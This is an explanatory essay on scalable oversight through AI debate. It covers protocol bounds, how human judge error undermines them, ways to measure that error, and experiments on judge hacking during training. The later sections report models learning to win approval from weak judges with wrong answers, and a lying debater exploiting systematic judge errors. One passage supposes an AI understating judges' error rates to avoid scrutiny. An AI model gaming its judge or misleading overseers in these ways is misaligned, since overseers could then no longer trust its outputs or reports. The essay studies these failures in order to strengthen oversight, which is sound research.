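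The converse is false. A low ρ means that fatal errors are easy to find by sampling, but the conclusion may not survive a mistake by the person who checks the sample. Suppose that Alice lists 100 answers but her conclusion depends on only one of them. The conclusion's ρ is 1, the lowest value possible for a conclusion that can change at all, because Bob knows exactly where to look. Yet getting that one answer wrong reverses the conclusion.

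Bob's weights also bear on the choice of μ, the distribution against which designers measure errors. Dividing the weights by ρ gives a distribution in which every set of answers that could flip the conclusion has total weight of at least 1/ρ, and no other distribution guarantees more. So 1/ρ is the most error that a claim could tolerate if designers chose μ entirely in its favour. For the claim that depends on one answer, that μ puts all its weight on the one question, which the human has to answer correctly.

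### Drawing one sub-claim at a time

Li and colleagues use Bob's weights to run the debate. They fix a limit on ρ and a number of levels, d, and each run then goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, splits her claim into sub-claims and states whether each is true. Her stated answers must imply her conclusion under the agreed rule, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates ρ for this step. If it is over the limit, Alice loses.
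3. Otherwise, Bob draws one sub-claim at random, with probabilities proportional to his weights tᵢ, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.
4. After d levels, a human judges the last sub-claim. Alice wins if the human's answer matches hers.

If Alice's claim is false, some of her answers to the sub-claims must be false too. Correcting all of them would reverse her conclusion, so they form a sensitive block, and Bob's weights on that block add up to at least 1. His weights total at most ρ, so he draws a false sub-claim with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice must then defend that sub-claim, and the same reasoning applies one level down. After d levels, the human sees a false answer with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ.

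For 66 of 99 papers, Bob has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of drawing one that Alice has misreported. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance (about 1.6%) of catching her. If the human is always right, an honest Alice never loses, so a single loss shows that she lied, and 191 runs will catch a lying Alice at least 95% of the time. If each claim splits into 99, the full tree has 970,299 final questions.

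Bob only has to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on her answers, not which of them are false, so she gains nothing by obfuscating. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee covers every individual claim. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, and the guarantee holds only on average over many questions.

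Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can question but not look inside. If the tree has three levels and every split has a ρ of at least 4, a checker who can see the whole tree and has an honest Bob's help still needs at least 58 human answers to be right 95% of the time. In general, a checker who may be wrong with probability κ needs at least (1 − 2κ)ρᵈ answers. This is because, however the checker spreads its questions, at most a ρ⁻ᵈ share of them falls on some set of answers that would reverse the conclusion if they were wrong, and a liar can put the errors there.

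The bound assumes that the final questions are all different and that Bob can learn the answers only by asking the human. A real Bob may already know many of them, and Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use that knowledge. Under their assumptions, following the rule that only small or robust arguments deserve trust requires about ρᵈ human answers. Even a robust argument needs many answers if it is deep. With a ρ of 4, ten levels would take about a million.

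### When the last answer is wrong

All of this concerns false statements by Alice. In the theorem, as in other formal analyses of debate, the human's final answer is correct by definition, so the limit on ρ does not guard against mistakes in that answer.

Li and colleagues don't calculate what happens if the human errs, but their theorem makes it easy to do. Let e be the probability that a run ends on a question that the human gets wrong, and suppose that Bob draws sub-claims as prescribed. An honest Alice loses only when the human errs, so her chance of losing a run is at most e. A dishonest Alice reaches a false final answer with a probability of at least ρ⁻ᵈ, but a human error may save her, so her chance of losing is at least ρ⁻ᵈ − e. Repeated runs are guaranteed to tell the two apart only if the first number is smaller than the second:

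e < ρ⁻ᵈ − e, or e < ½ρ⁻ᵈ.

For a ρ of 4 and three levels, e has to be below about 0.8%.

| ρ | Levels | Minimum chance of reaching a false answer | e must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 2 | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 3 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 50 | 2 | 0.04% | 0.02% |

Here e covers only the questions this debate can lead to, which is the narrowest choice of μ. Alice influences which questions those are because she decides how to split each claim.

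The limit comes from systematic errors, which can all fall where they help a liar. Random errors by the human, equally likely on true and false answers, hurt honest and dishonest debaters almost equally. At a random error rate of 5%, an honest Alice loses 5% of runs and a dishonest one loses at least 6.4%. Designers who know the error rate can tell the two apart with about 3,000 runs. A panel of judges would also help, and adds little work when a run asks only one question. But if all the judges share a false belief about 5% of the questions, a liar whose false answers all fall within that 5% can avoid ever losing, while an honest Alice may lose 5% of runs.

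Even an error rate below the limit increases the number of runs needed. Suppose e is 0.5%, with a ρ of 4 and three levels. The designers can no longer treat a single loss as proof of lying, because an honest Alice who lost 0.5% of her runs would get through 191 runs without a loss only 38% of the time. They have to count losses and distinguish a loss rate of at most 0.5% from one of at least 1.1%. To keep the risk of each kind of mistake near 5%, they need about 2,600 runs, almost 14 times as many as with a perfect human.

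Reading the full tree would not remove the sensitivity to human error. Suppose that at each of the three levels, 66 of 99 sub-claims support the claim above. Overturning the conclusion takes 17 reversals at the top level. Each of those takes 17 reversals at the next level, and each of those takes 17 wrong human answers. So even though every step has a margin of 17 sub-claims, 4,913 wrong answers, or 0.5% of the total, can overturn the conclusion if they fall in the worst places.

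### What a single human answer has to bear

Theorists have mostly tried to reduce the number of things a judge must look at. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge has to read, from the input and the debaters' statements together, to reach the right verdict. They consider a computation carried out by a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob then names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, if there is one. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads log₂(s) bits to learn which gate Bob means, and three more for that gate's output and its two inputs:

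log₂(s) + 3.

For a million gates this comes to 23 bits, and for a trillion it comes to 43. Any question whose answer depends on all the bits of a million-bit input needs at least 20 queries, and the upper bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove grows very slowly with the computation. Their summary of the result, about 20 queries for a million-bit input however complex the problem, leaves out this growth. They also show that letting the judge choose bits at random would save at most about three queries.

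Most of these 23 bits only give the location to check, and the check itself is mechanical, so they don't represent 23 human judgements. The paper leaves open how questions about human values would change the count. It also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Alice can write out every gate, however many there are. Bob always finds the faulty gate, which rules out obfuscated arguments.

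A protocol that uses fewer answers depends more on each one. If Bob may choose the disputed step, he can defeat a true claim by picking a single step that the human gets wrong, as happened with the number 91. Drawing the step at random stops him from targeting such errors. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob's weights depend only on the agreed rule and Alice's stated answers, so the people running the debate could calculate the weights and draw the step themselves. An honest Alice would then lose only when the draw landed on a human error. However, a lying Alice would escape whenever the draw missed her false answers, so the runs have to be repeated.

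Repetition can take more work than it saves. Suppose a single level has 99 papers, 66 of them supporting, so that someone who read everything could wrongly reject 16 of the 66 and still find a majority. If the human is wrong about two of the papers, an honest Alice loses 3% of runs and a dishonest one at least 23%, and about 25 runs are enough to tell them apart. If the human is wrong about eight, the figures are 12% and 14%, and telling them apart takes more than 5,000 runs, which is far more work than reading all 99 papers.

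Designers can also put the extra human effort into the final question. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question as well as polling several people. If people answer about 5% of final questions wrongly, and errors on five different phrasings are independent, the majority answer is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. That would be well under the 0.8% limit for a three-level debate with a ρ of 4, but each run would need five times as many human answers. Rephrasing can correct mistakes caused by the wording, but probably not those caused by a false belief about the subject.

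## Can the human error rate be measured?

In his comment on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Wei Dai asks how anyone could check by experiment that the judges' true error rate, e, stays within the tolerance, ε. Counting errors requires the correct answers, which nobody has for many of the questions people would want human judges to answer.

Irving replies that a team with more expertise and more time can sometimes give more accurate answers. If designers also know the distribution of questions, μ, which he says is hard, they can make a rough estimate of the error rate. Two other methods don't need such a team, but each relies on an assumption in place of the team's answers. One infers errors from how often judges disagree, and the other predicts them from circumstances such as the judge's tiredness or the question's difficulty.

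### Questions with known answers

The usual way to test judges is to give them questions whose answers are already known. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms*, describe two drawbacks of doing this with online workers. Someone has to pay experts to find the correct answers. The questions also need changing often, because workers share the answers and then do well on the test while still making mistakes in their real work.

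Showing that an error rate is small takes many questions. A judge who answers 99 in a row correctly has an error rate below 3%, with 95% confidence. A three-level debate with a ρ of 4 needs a rate below about 0.8%, and showing that with the same confidence takes 373 correct answers in a row. Even a judge with a true error rate of 0.5% would get 373 in a row right only 15% of the time, so a test that such a judge would usually pass needs several thousand questions.

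These figures assume that the test questions are a random sample from μ. Questions with known answers rarely are, because they were easy enough for someone to settle. If μ is the induced distribution, designers can build a more representative test by sampling the questions that debaters sent to people and asking specialists to answer them. But the specialists won't be able to settle every question. If they can't settle 20% of the sample, and the judges are wrong on 1% of the rest, the judges' error rate on the whole sample could be anything from 0.8% to 20.8%.

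In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts work with an AI system that knows more than they do, and experts who know more than the system grade the result. Bowman and colleagues' experiment with an unreliable language model was an early example. Sandwiching doesn't work in fields where no available expert is better than the AI, which are the fields where scalable oversight matters most.

Researchers can also plant errors and see who finds them. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) contains correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, a constructed language, with expert notes on what is wrong with the flawed ones. Researchers can use these notes to check whether a judge who rejects a solution has found the real flaw. Judges can reach the right verdict for bad reasons. In the programming set, human programmers found problems in 323 of 648 AI-written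 arguments whose verdict was right. If human judges often make similar mistakes in their reasoning, counting only wrong verdicts will overstate their reliability. Tests with planted errors also measure only how often people miss the kinds of errors that someone thought to plant.

### Experiments with non-expert judges

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts of Bowman and colleagues' experiment and suggest a reason for the participants' gains that has little to do with oversight. On the factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6 for wrong answers), and they did best when they sent none. This fits a strategy of answering the questions you know and accepting the model's answers to the others. Someone who knows 40% of the answers and uses a model that is right 70% of the time would score 82%, without catching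 any of the model's mistakes on unfamiliar questions. The strategy stops helping once the model correctly answers every question the person knows.

The message counts are weak evidence for this, because people probably also talk longer about questions they find hard. The strategy also can't explain the gains on the study's other set of questions, about long stories that participants had no time to read in full. On those questions, Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy.

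They then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, and those who also read the arguments were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model alone.

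The main experiment allowed much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each question they saw GPT-4's answer, with a warning that its answers were mostly but not always correct, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Freelancers were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it. Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have given a score of 75%.

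The participants' notes help explain why research made them more confident even in wrong answers. Many treated finding nothing against an answer as evidence for it. GPT-4's lists of suggestions were also of limited use. For the 12 questions it got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) analysed 507 judgements by people recruited online, on ten scientific and technological topics such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Each person chose between a true and a false statement and rated their confidence. Most then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one of the statements, and chose again. Others questioned a single AI adviser, which defended the true statement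 in some sessions and the false one in others.

Among the 92 people who judged a debate on their own and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. Guessing again at random would also have raised the group's score, since it started below 50%, but would have produced about 1.4 switches to the right answer for every switch away from it. The actual ratio was nearly 5 to 1. Among the 80 people with a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

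With so few people, these numbers give only a rough estimate of the error rate. If 53 out of 92 judges are right after a debate, the true error rate could plausibly be from 33% to 53%. The nine-point gap in final accuracy between the debate and adviser groups could also be due to chance. However, an earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested people on claims about COVID-19. Judges who began with mainstream scientific views improved from 64.2% to 71.1% with debate, and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% with a single adviser.

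After the experiment, Carro and colleagues also sorted 216 judges into 72 groups of three and combined each group's votes. When more confident judges had more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With equal votes it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, so weighting added two correct groups after the debate. In a separate condition, discussion among judges didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards.

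The voting results are weak evidence of whether the judges' errors were random or shared. Across the three conditions that supplied the votes, about 59% of judges were right after the debate. At that accuracy, a majority vote of three judges would be right about 63% of the time if their errors were independent, and 59% of the time if they always made the same mistakes. A sample of 72 groups is far too small to distinguish these two rates.

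### Why the results differ

Participants in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment had to find the case against a wrong answer themselves, whereas judges of a debate were given it. Always believing the single adviser in Carro and colleagues' experiment would have made a judge right about half the time, while always believing GPT-4, which gave the answer it thought best, would have made a participant in Recchia and colleagues' experiment right 75% of the time. Recchia and colleagues know of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges do better than consulting a leading model that argued for its own choice of answer.

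Carro and colleagues' debates probably wouldn't have passed such a test either. Their study also used weaker AI models as judges, and these picked the right statement about 80% of the time before reading any debate, as long as the researchers hadn't told them to hold a particular belief. Asking one of those models would have been more accurate than asking a person who had read a debate. But believing the model gives no protection if it has learned to give wrong answers that people accept, and the judges are there to prevent that.

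Both studies used questions with two possible answers. Carro and colleagues' questions were hard because the subjects were unfamiliar, and they didn't require long chains of reasoning. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and didn't have specialists check them. A specialist might well want to qualify one general statement they used to sort judges into well-informed and misinformed, that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs. Neither study trained an AI system to win judges over, and such training could change the error rate.

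The error rates in both studies are also far above what Li and colleagues' protocol can tolerate. Even a one-level debate with a ρ of 4 needs e to be below 12.5%, and these judges were wrong between a quarter and almost half of the time. But that limit applies to the small questions left after the debaters split up a claim, and people might do much better on those. Neither study split up its questions, so neither measured the error rate that matters for the theory.

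### Inferring errors from agreement

Suppose two judges answer the same yes-or-no questions independently, and each is wrong with probability p. They agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so they agree on a share

q = (1 − p)² + p²

of the questions. If they agree 82% of the time, each is right 90% of the time, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. An accuracy of 10% would fit equally well, so the method has to assume that judges are right more often than not. Apart from that, it needs no correct answers at all.

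The method goes back to Dawid and Skene, who proposed it in 1979 for estimating patients' true responses from recorded answers. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies the method's key assumption as independence given the truth, which means that once the correct answer to a question is fixed, knowing one judge's answer doesn't help predict another's.

Two judges aren't enough if their abilities may differ. Agreement of 82% could also come from one perfect judge and one who is wrong 18% of the time. A third judge removes the ambiguity. For judges 1 and 2, with error rates p₁ and p₂, Joglekar and colleagues start from

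q₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

which is the same as 2q₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2p₁)(1 − 2p₂). Multiplying this by the matching expression for judges 1 and 3, and dividing by the one for judges 2 and 3, leaves (1 − 2p₁)². The first judge's error rate is therefore

p₁ = ½ − ½ √[(2q₁₂ − 1)(2q₁₃ − 1) / (2q₂₃ − 1)],

and the other two follow in the same way. For example, if judges 1 and 2 agree on 86% of questions, 1 and 3 on 77%, and 2 and 3 on 74%, their error rates are 5%, 10% and 20%.

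Three judges are enough to measure their error rates, even if each mistakes "yes" for "no" more often than the reverse, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) explains. Three judges can answer a question in eight combinations, whose frequencies add up to 100%, so the data supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: two error rates for each judge and the share of questions to which the answer is "yes". Two judges aren't enough, because they supply only three numbers for five unknowns. If each question gets only one judgement, from a judge of unknown reliability, the data generally can't determine how accurate an AI system's outputs are, according to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026).

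The estimates are rough unless there are many questions. In simulations by Joglekar and colleagues with three workers and 100 questions, the range that had a 50% chance of containing a worker's error rate was about seven percentage points wide. A range with a 95% chance of containing it would be about 20 points wide.

More questions won't help if the judges aren't independent. Suppose three judges hold the same false beliefs about 10% of the questions and are otherwise perfect. They always agree, so every q is 100% and the formula gives each judge an error rate of zero. The table shows the estimates the formula would give in this case and three others after an unlimited number of questions.

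| Three judges | True error rates | Estimates from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Share false beliefs about 10% of questions, otherwise perfect | 10% each | 0% each |
| Share the same false beliefs, and each also slips at random 5% of the time | 14% each | 5% each |
| Two share the false beliefs, the third is always right | 10%, 10%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 10% |
| Perfect on 90% of questions, but each is wrong 80% of the time on the rest | 8% each | 1.6% each |

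The formula measures how often a judge departs from what the others tend to say, so in the third row it attributes all the errors to the only judge who makes none. The last row shows that the method can fail even when judges hold different beliefs, as long as some questions mislead most people. If ε were 3%, these judges would appear to be well within that limit while making nearly three times as many errors as it allows.

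*Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) puts the condition in practical terms by requiring that errors come from pure mistakes or inattention, not from biases related to the content. Agreement can therefore measure random error, which repeated asking would remove anyway, but it misses the systematic error that Irving's protocol is meant to withstand. Joglekar and colleagues acknowledge that differences in difficulty make workers' errors somewhat correlated, but report that their method is still very useful on real data. That is plausible for their purpose of identifying workers who make too many mistakes, but much less reassuring for someone who needs to know that nobody's error rate exceeds 3%.

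If errors aren't independent, researchers can only calculate a range of possible error rates. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) takes this approach with language models, because models that share training data may make the same mistakes. People who learned from the same textbooks may do so too.

Disagreement between judges sets a minimum for the error rate, whether or not the judges are independent. When two judges give different answers to a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 10% of questions, their error rates add up to at least 10%, so at least one of them is wrong 5% of the time or more. But agreement doesn't set a maximum, since judges who agree on every question could be wrong about any share of the questions. Comparing judges can therefore refute the claim that e is below ε, but can't confirm it.

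### Predicting when people will be wrong

A third approach is to model how errors depend on circumstances such as fatigue and task difficulty, as Roger Dearnaley urges in his comment on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He notes that some causes produce mostly random errors, while others, such as manipulation, can produce them in a predictable direction. If designers knew how each cause affects accuracy, they could estimate the error rate for questions whose answers nobody knows.

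*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, applies this idea to reward models. It adjusts the usual formula for predicting which of two outputs a person will choose so that the formula accounts for how well the choice is likely to match the person's true preferences. In a test with unreliable feedback, the resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained by existing methods.

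A simple version of such an adjustment multiplies the difference between the two rewards by a reliability factor, β:

Pr[first output preferred] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂))).

When β is close to zero, the person chooses almost at random, and the reward model learns little from the choice. The formula works for random errors, but any positive β implies that people choose the better output more than half the time. If they consistently prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, β would have to be negative for such comparisons, and someone would have to know which ones they are.

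Judges' own confidence is one readily available predictor of whether they are right. When Carro and colleagues kept only the post-debate judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the judgements remained. The link between confidence and accuracy also depends on how people became confident. A single adviser raised confidence without improving accuracy, and Recchia and colleagues' participants grew more confident in wrong answers as they did research. Anyone who used the debate results to infer accuracy from confidence would have overestimated accuracy in those other settings.

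Anyone using such a model needs data from questions with known answers, and has to assume that the same pattern holds for other questions. Suppose people are wrong on 5% of easy questions, 10% of moderate ones and 20% of hard ones. We can't determine from these data whether the error rate on questions too hard for any expert to answer is, say, 40%, or 80% because those questions are also misleading.

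Dearnaley would like to leave the study of human error to AI systems, but he recognises that this is circular, because a system must already be fairly well aligned before people can rely on it to do the research honestly. The same problem applies to measuring e. If an AI system estimates how often its judges are wrong, and designers use the estimate to decide how closely to check that system, it has a reason to understate the error rate.

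### When the answer key is wrong

A test with known answers works only if its answer key is more accurate than the judges. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues asked clinicians to answer 319 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a medical exam dataset. The clinicians could look things up, and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. Individually, they agreed with the official key only 51% to 59% of the time. On 97 questions, neither of the two clinicians who answered chose the official answer.

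It isn't clear who was wrong about those 97. The key may be wrong, the clinicians may have made mistakes, or the mostly British clinicians may have followed different medical practice from the Americans who wrote the questions. The clinicians had also seen GPT-4's answers, which may have influenced them. One clinician agreed with the key on 45.6% of the first 149 questions. The researchers then told the clinicians that, according to the key, the model was right on only 20% of the questions, and this clinician's agreement rose to 57.6% on the rest. The other clinicians' agreement hardly changed.

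The MedQA questions were also unusual, because the researchers picked four in five of them from those where GPT-4's answer differed from the key. This tends to pick out mistakes in the key. Suppose a key to 1,000 questions has 20 wrong answers, and a model gets those 20 right but makes mistakes on 50 others. The key is wrong on 2% of all the questions, but on 29% (20 of 70) of those where it differs from the model.

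Experts in other fields disagreed as well. Twenty specialists, 17 of whom had a PhD in a relevant subject, reviewed a set of graduate-level science questions. Their disagreements with the original question writers led Recchia and colleagues to mark seven of 198 questions as unreliable. In surgery, two medically trained reviewers checked 2,383 sentences from AI-written arguments, and on 479 of them only one reviewer saw a problem. If each sentence either had a serious problem or didn't, one reviewer was wrong on each of those 479, so the two reviewers' average error rate was at least 10%. In Lojban, one expert rejected both possible answers to 18 of 48 questions because of a grammatical rule. The other expert replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking the rule makes a sentence ungrammatical, so it is doubtful whether there was an error to count.

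Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics for AI systems, but many contained errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. The corrected version, released in June and described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

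Software tests have similar faults. SWE-bench Verified measures whether AI systems can fix problems in real programs. Its creators had already screened out impossible tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 of its 500 tasks. At least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that rejected working solutions. The auditors had chosen these tasks because models often failed them, so 59.4% isn't the error rate for the whole benchmark. The faulty tasks they found make up about 16% of the 500.

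OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes a similar review of SWE-bench Pro, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed.

AI systems helped expose many of these mistakes, either by flagging them directly or by repeatedly failing tasks that had faulty tests. People don't need to trust the AI to benefit from this, because a mathematician, for example, can check a specific error once someone has pointed it out. This help is less useful for judgements that nobody can settle even after a possible mistake has been identified.

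Errors in the answer key also limit how small an error rate anyone can measure. Suppose judges are wrong on 1% of yes-or-no questions and the key is wrong on 5%, independently. The judges will differ from the key on 5.9% of questions, so they will appear to exceed an ε of 3% even though their true error rate is well below it. If instead the judges learned from the same sources as the people who wrote the key, and are wrong about exactly the same 5% of questions, they will get a perfect score.

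## Does training push AI systems toward questions that humans get wrong?

Suppose a team with a reliable answer key finds that human judges are wrong about 1% of an AI system's outputs. The team then trains the system to win those judges' approval. The judges are as good as before, but the system now produces different outputs, and the judges may be wrong about far more than 1% of them.

Training can push AI systems toward outputs that humans misjudge because it rewards whatever the judge approves, including mistakes. Suppose 60 of every 100 outputs are right, and the judge approves all 60 along with four of the 40 wrong ones. The four earn the same reward as the 60. If the system learned to produce only outputs like these 64, in the same proportions, its accuracy would rise from 60% to about 94%, but the judge's error rate would also rise, from 4% to 6.25%. The reward doesn't keep those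 proportions fixed, so if approved mistakes are easier to produce than right answers, further training can make them more and more common. Researchers use the term judge hacking for cases where an AI system learns to win approval through the judge's mistakes instead of by being right.

### How much can training multiply the error rate?

Let p(z) be how often a question-and-output pair z occurs before training, and q(z) how often it occurs afterwards. Suppose no pair becomes more than κ times as frequent. Adding up the frequencies of all the pairs that the judge gets wrong then gives

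e after training = Σ q(z) ≤ κ Σ p(z) = κ × (e before training).

In the example above, each approved output became 100/64, or about 1.56, times as frequent. Since 100/64 × 4% is 6.25%, the error rate can rise to the bound.

The easiest case to work out is best-of-n selection, in which the system writes n outputs and developers keep the one that the judge rates highest. An output can win only if it is among the n, and the chance of that is at most n times its ordinary frequency, so κ is at most n. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) describes the exact probabilities for a pool of N ranked outputs. The output ranked r, counting up from the worst, wins with probability

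(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 outputs and n = 10, the top-ranked output's chance of being selected rises about ninefold, from 2% to 18%.

Best-of-n also has a slightly tighter limit. The judge can be wrong about the winning output only if it is wrong about at least one of the n outputs. With an original error rate of 1%, the chance that it is wrong about the winner is therefore at most 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

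| Outputs to choose from (n) | Bound from κ = n | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 4% | 3.9% |
| 16 | 16% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% |

At n = 100, the κ bound doesn't rule out any error rate, and the tighter limit still allows the judge to be wrong most of the time. A protocol with an error tolerance of 3% could work at n = 3 but not at n = 4.

Whether the error rate gets this high depends on how the judge's mistakes are spread across questions. If one output in 100 on every question wrongly gets the judge's top rating, selection reaches the limit. But if the judge misjudges every output on 1% of the questions and none on the rest, best-of-n leaves the rate at 1%, because it only chooses among answers to the same question. Debaters have more freedom because they influence which question the human finally receives. The effects of their selection also multiply, so if Alice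 submits the best of 20 solutions and Bob replies with the best of 10 critiques, a given pair of solution and critique can become up to 200 times as frequent.

Unlike best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning has no n to limit how far it moves a model. It can gradually teach a model to do things that the original model almost never did, as Wells, Velja and colleagues point out in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (2026). Researchers often track how far a model has moved with the KL divergence. This is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between each output's new frequency and its original frequency. A small KL divergence does not rule out a large shift toward outputs that the judge gets wrong. For example, if such outputs made up 1% of the original model's outputs, and the trained model produced only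 those, each 100 times as often as before, the KL divergence would be ln 100, or about 4.6.

### Measuring again during training

Designers can test the judges repeatedly on the induced distribution, which is the question-output pairs that the system currently sends them. If the judges were wrong 1% of the time at the last test, and no pair has more than doubled in frequency since, their error rate is still at most 2%. Ten doublings could make a pair 1,024 times as frequent, but if designers retest the judges after each doubling, the error rate between tests can be at most twice the last measured rate.

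This testing takes a lot of work. To stay within a tolerance of 3% until the next doubling, designers have to show at each test that the error rate is at most 1.5%. With 95% confidence, that takes 199 correct judgements in a row, on fresh outputs that specialists have also checked. Deciding when to test is also difficult, because harmless changes can raise κ as well as harmful ones. If a model starts opening every answer with the same polite phrase, the exact outputs that begin with it may become thousands of times as frequent without the judges making any more mistakes.

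Repeated tests also can't find mistakes that the specialists share with the judges, and they can miss rare mistakes. If one output in 1,000 fools the judges, a test of 300 outputs has a 74% chance of containing none of them. If such outputs became a hundred times more common after the test, they would make up 10% of the total. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on continued training to keep a system honest throughout deployment, and on using the system only where some errors are tolerable. Under such a plan, the outputs keep changing, so the judges need continued testing.

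### Judges that accept more and more wrong answers

Most experiments on judge hacking use AI judges, because reinforcement learning requires far more verdicts than people could supply. They also tend to use mathematics problems, so researchers can check the judge's verdicts against known answers.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small language models on school-level word problems. The reward came from a judge that saw the problem and the model's solution but not the correct answer. Wang set each judge's threshold before training so that it accepted 80% of right answers, then recorded how many wrong answers passed. These are some of the results for the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters:

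| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Model's accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% | 33%, 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 33%, 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33%, 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% | 33%, 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% | 33%, 21% |

The judges didn't change during training, but a test beforehand would have badly understated how often they would go wrong. Larger judges from the same family held up better, but even the best one ended up accepting nearly three times as large a share of wrong answers as before. Many of the wrong answers they accepted look ordinary. In one, the model correctly finds that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gives the total as 31 instead of 41.

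The judges' errors don't fully explain why the smaller model failed to improve, since Wang also found no detectable gain when rewarding it for truly correct answers. Rewarding the larger model for truly correct answers raised its accuracy by about five points. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller model's KL divergence was already between 5.0 and 7.3 when Wang first counted the judge as substantially fooled. At that divergence, a limit based on KL divergence would let even a 1% error rate rise to 100%.

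Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found the same thing when models trained on their own judgements. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while a hidden check against the correct answers showed accuracy staying at 20%. The judge must therefore have wrongly passed at least 52% of answers before training and at least 74% after, so it was poor to begin with.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton described a related pattern in 2022, in which optimising a learned reward model's score first improves real performance and then damages it. Wang's runs mostly showed the damage without the initial improvement.

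### Training an opponent as well

Debate is supposed to help because Bob can point out the mistakes that Alice's training would otherwise exploit. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind with much more capable models. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge supplies the reward. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training and solved about 67% of the problems on its own.

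In the baseline, Alice wrote a solution and the judge voted on it eight times. Her reward was the share of votes in her favour. In the debate version, Bob read her solution and wrote a short critique before the vote, and his reward was the share of votes against her. The same model played both roles. Kenton and colleagues also trained a model on the correct answers, to estimate how well an ideal judge would do.

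| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

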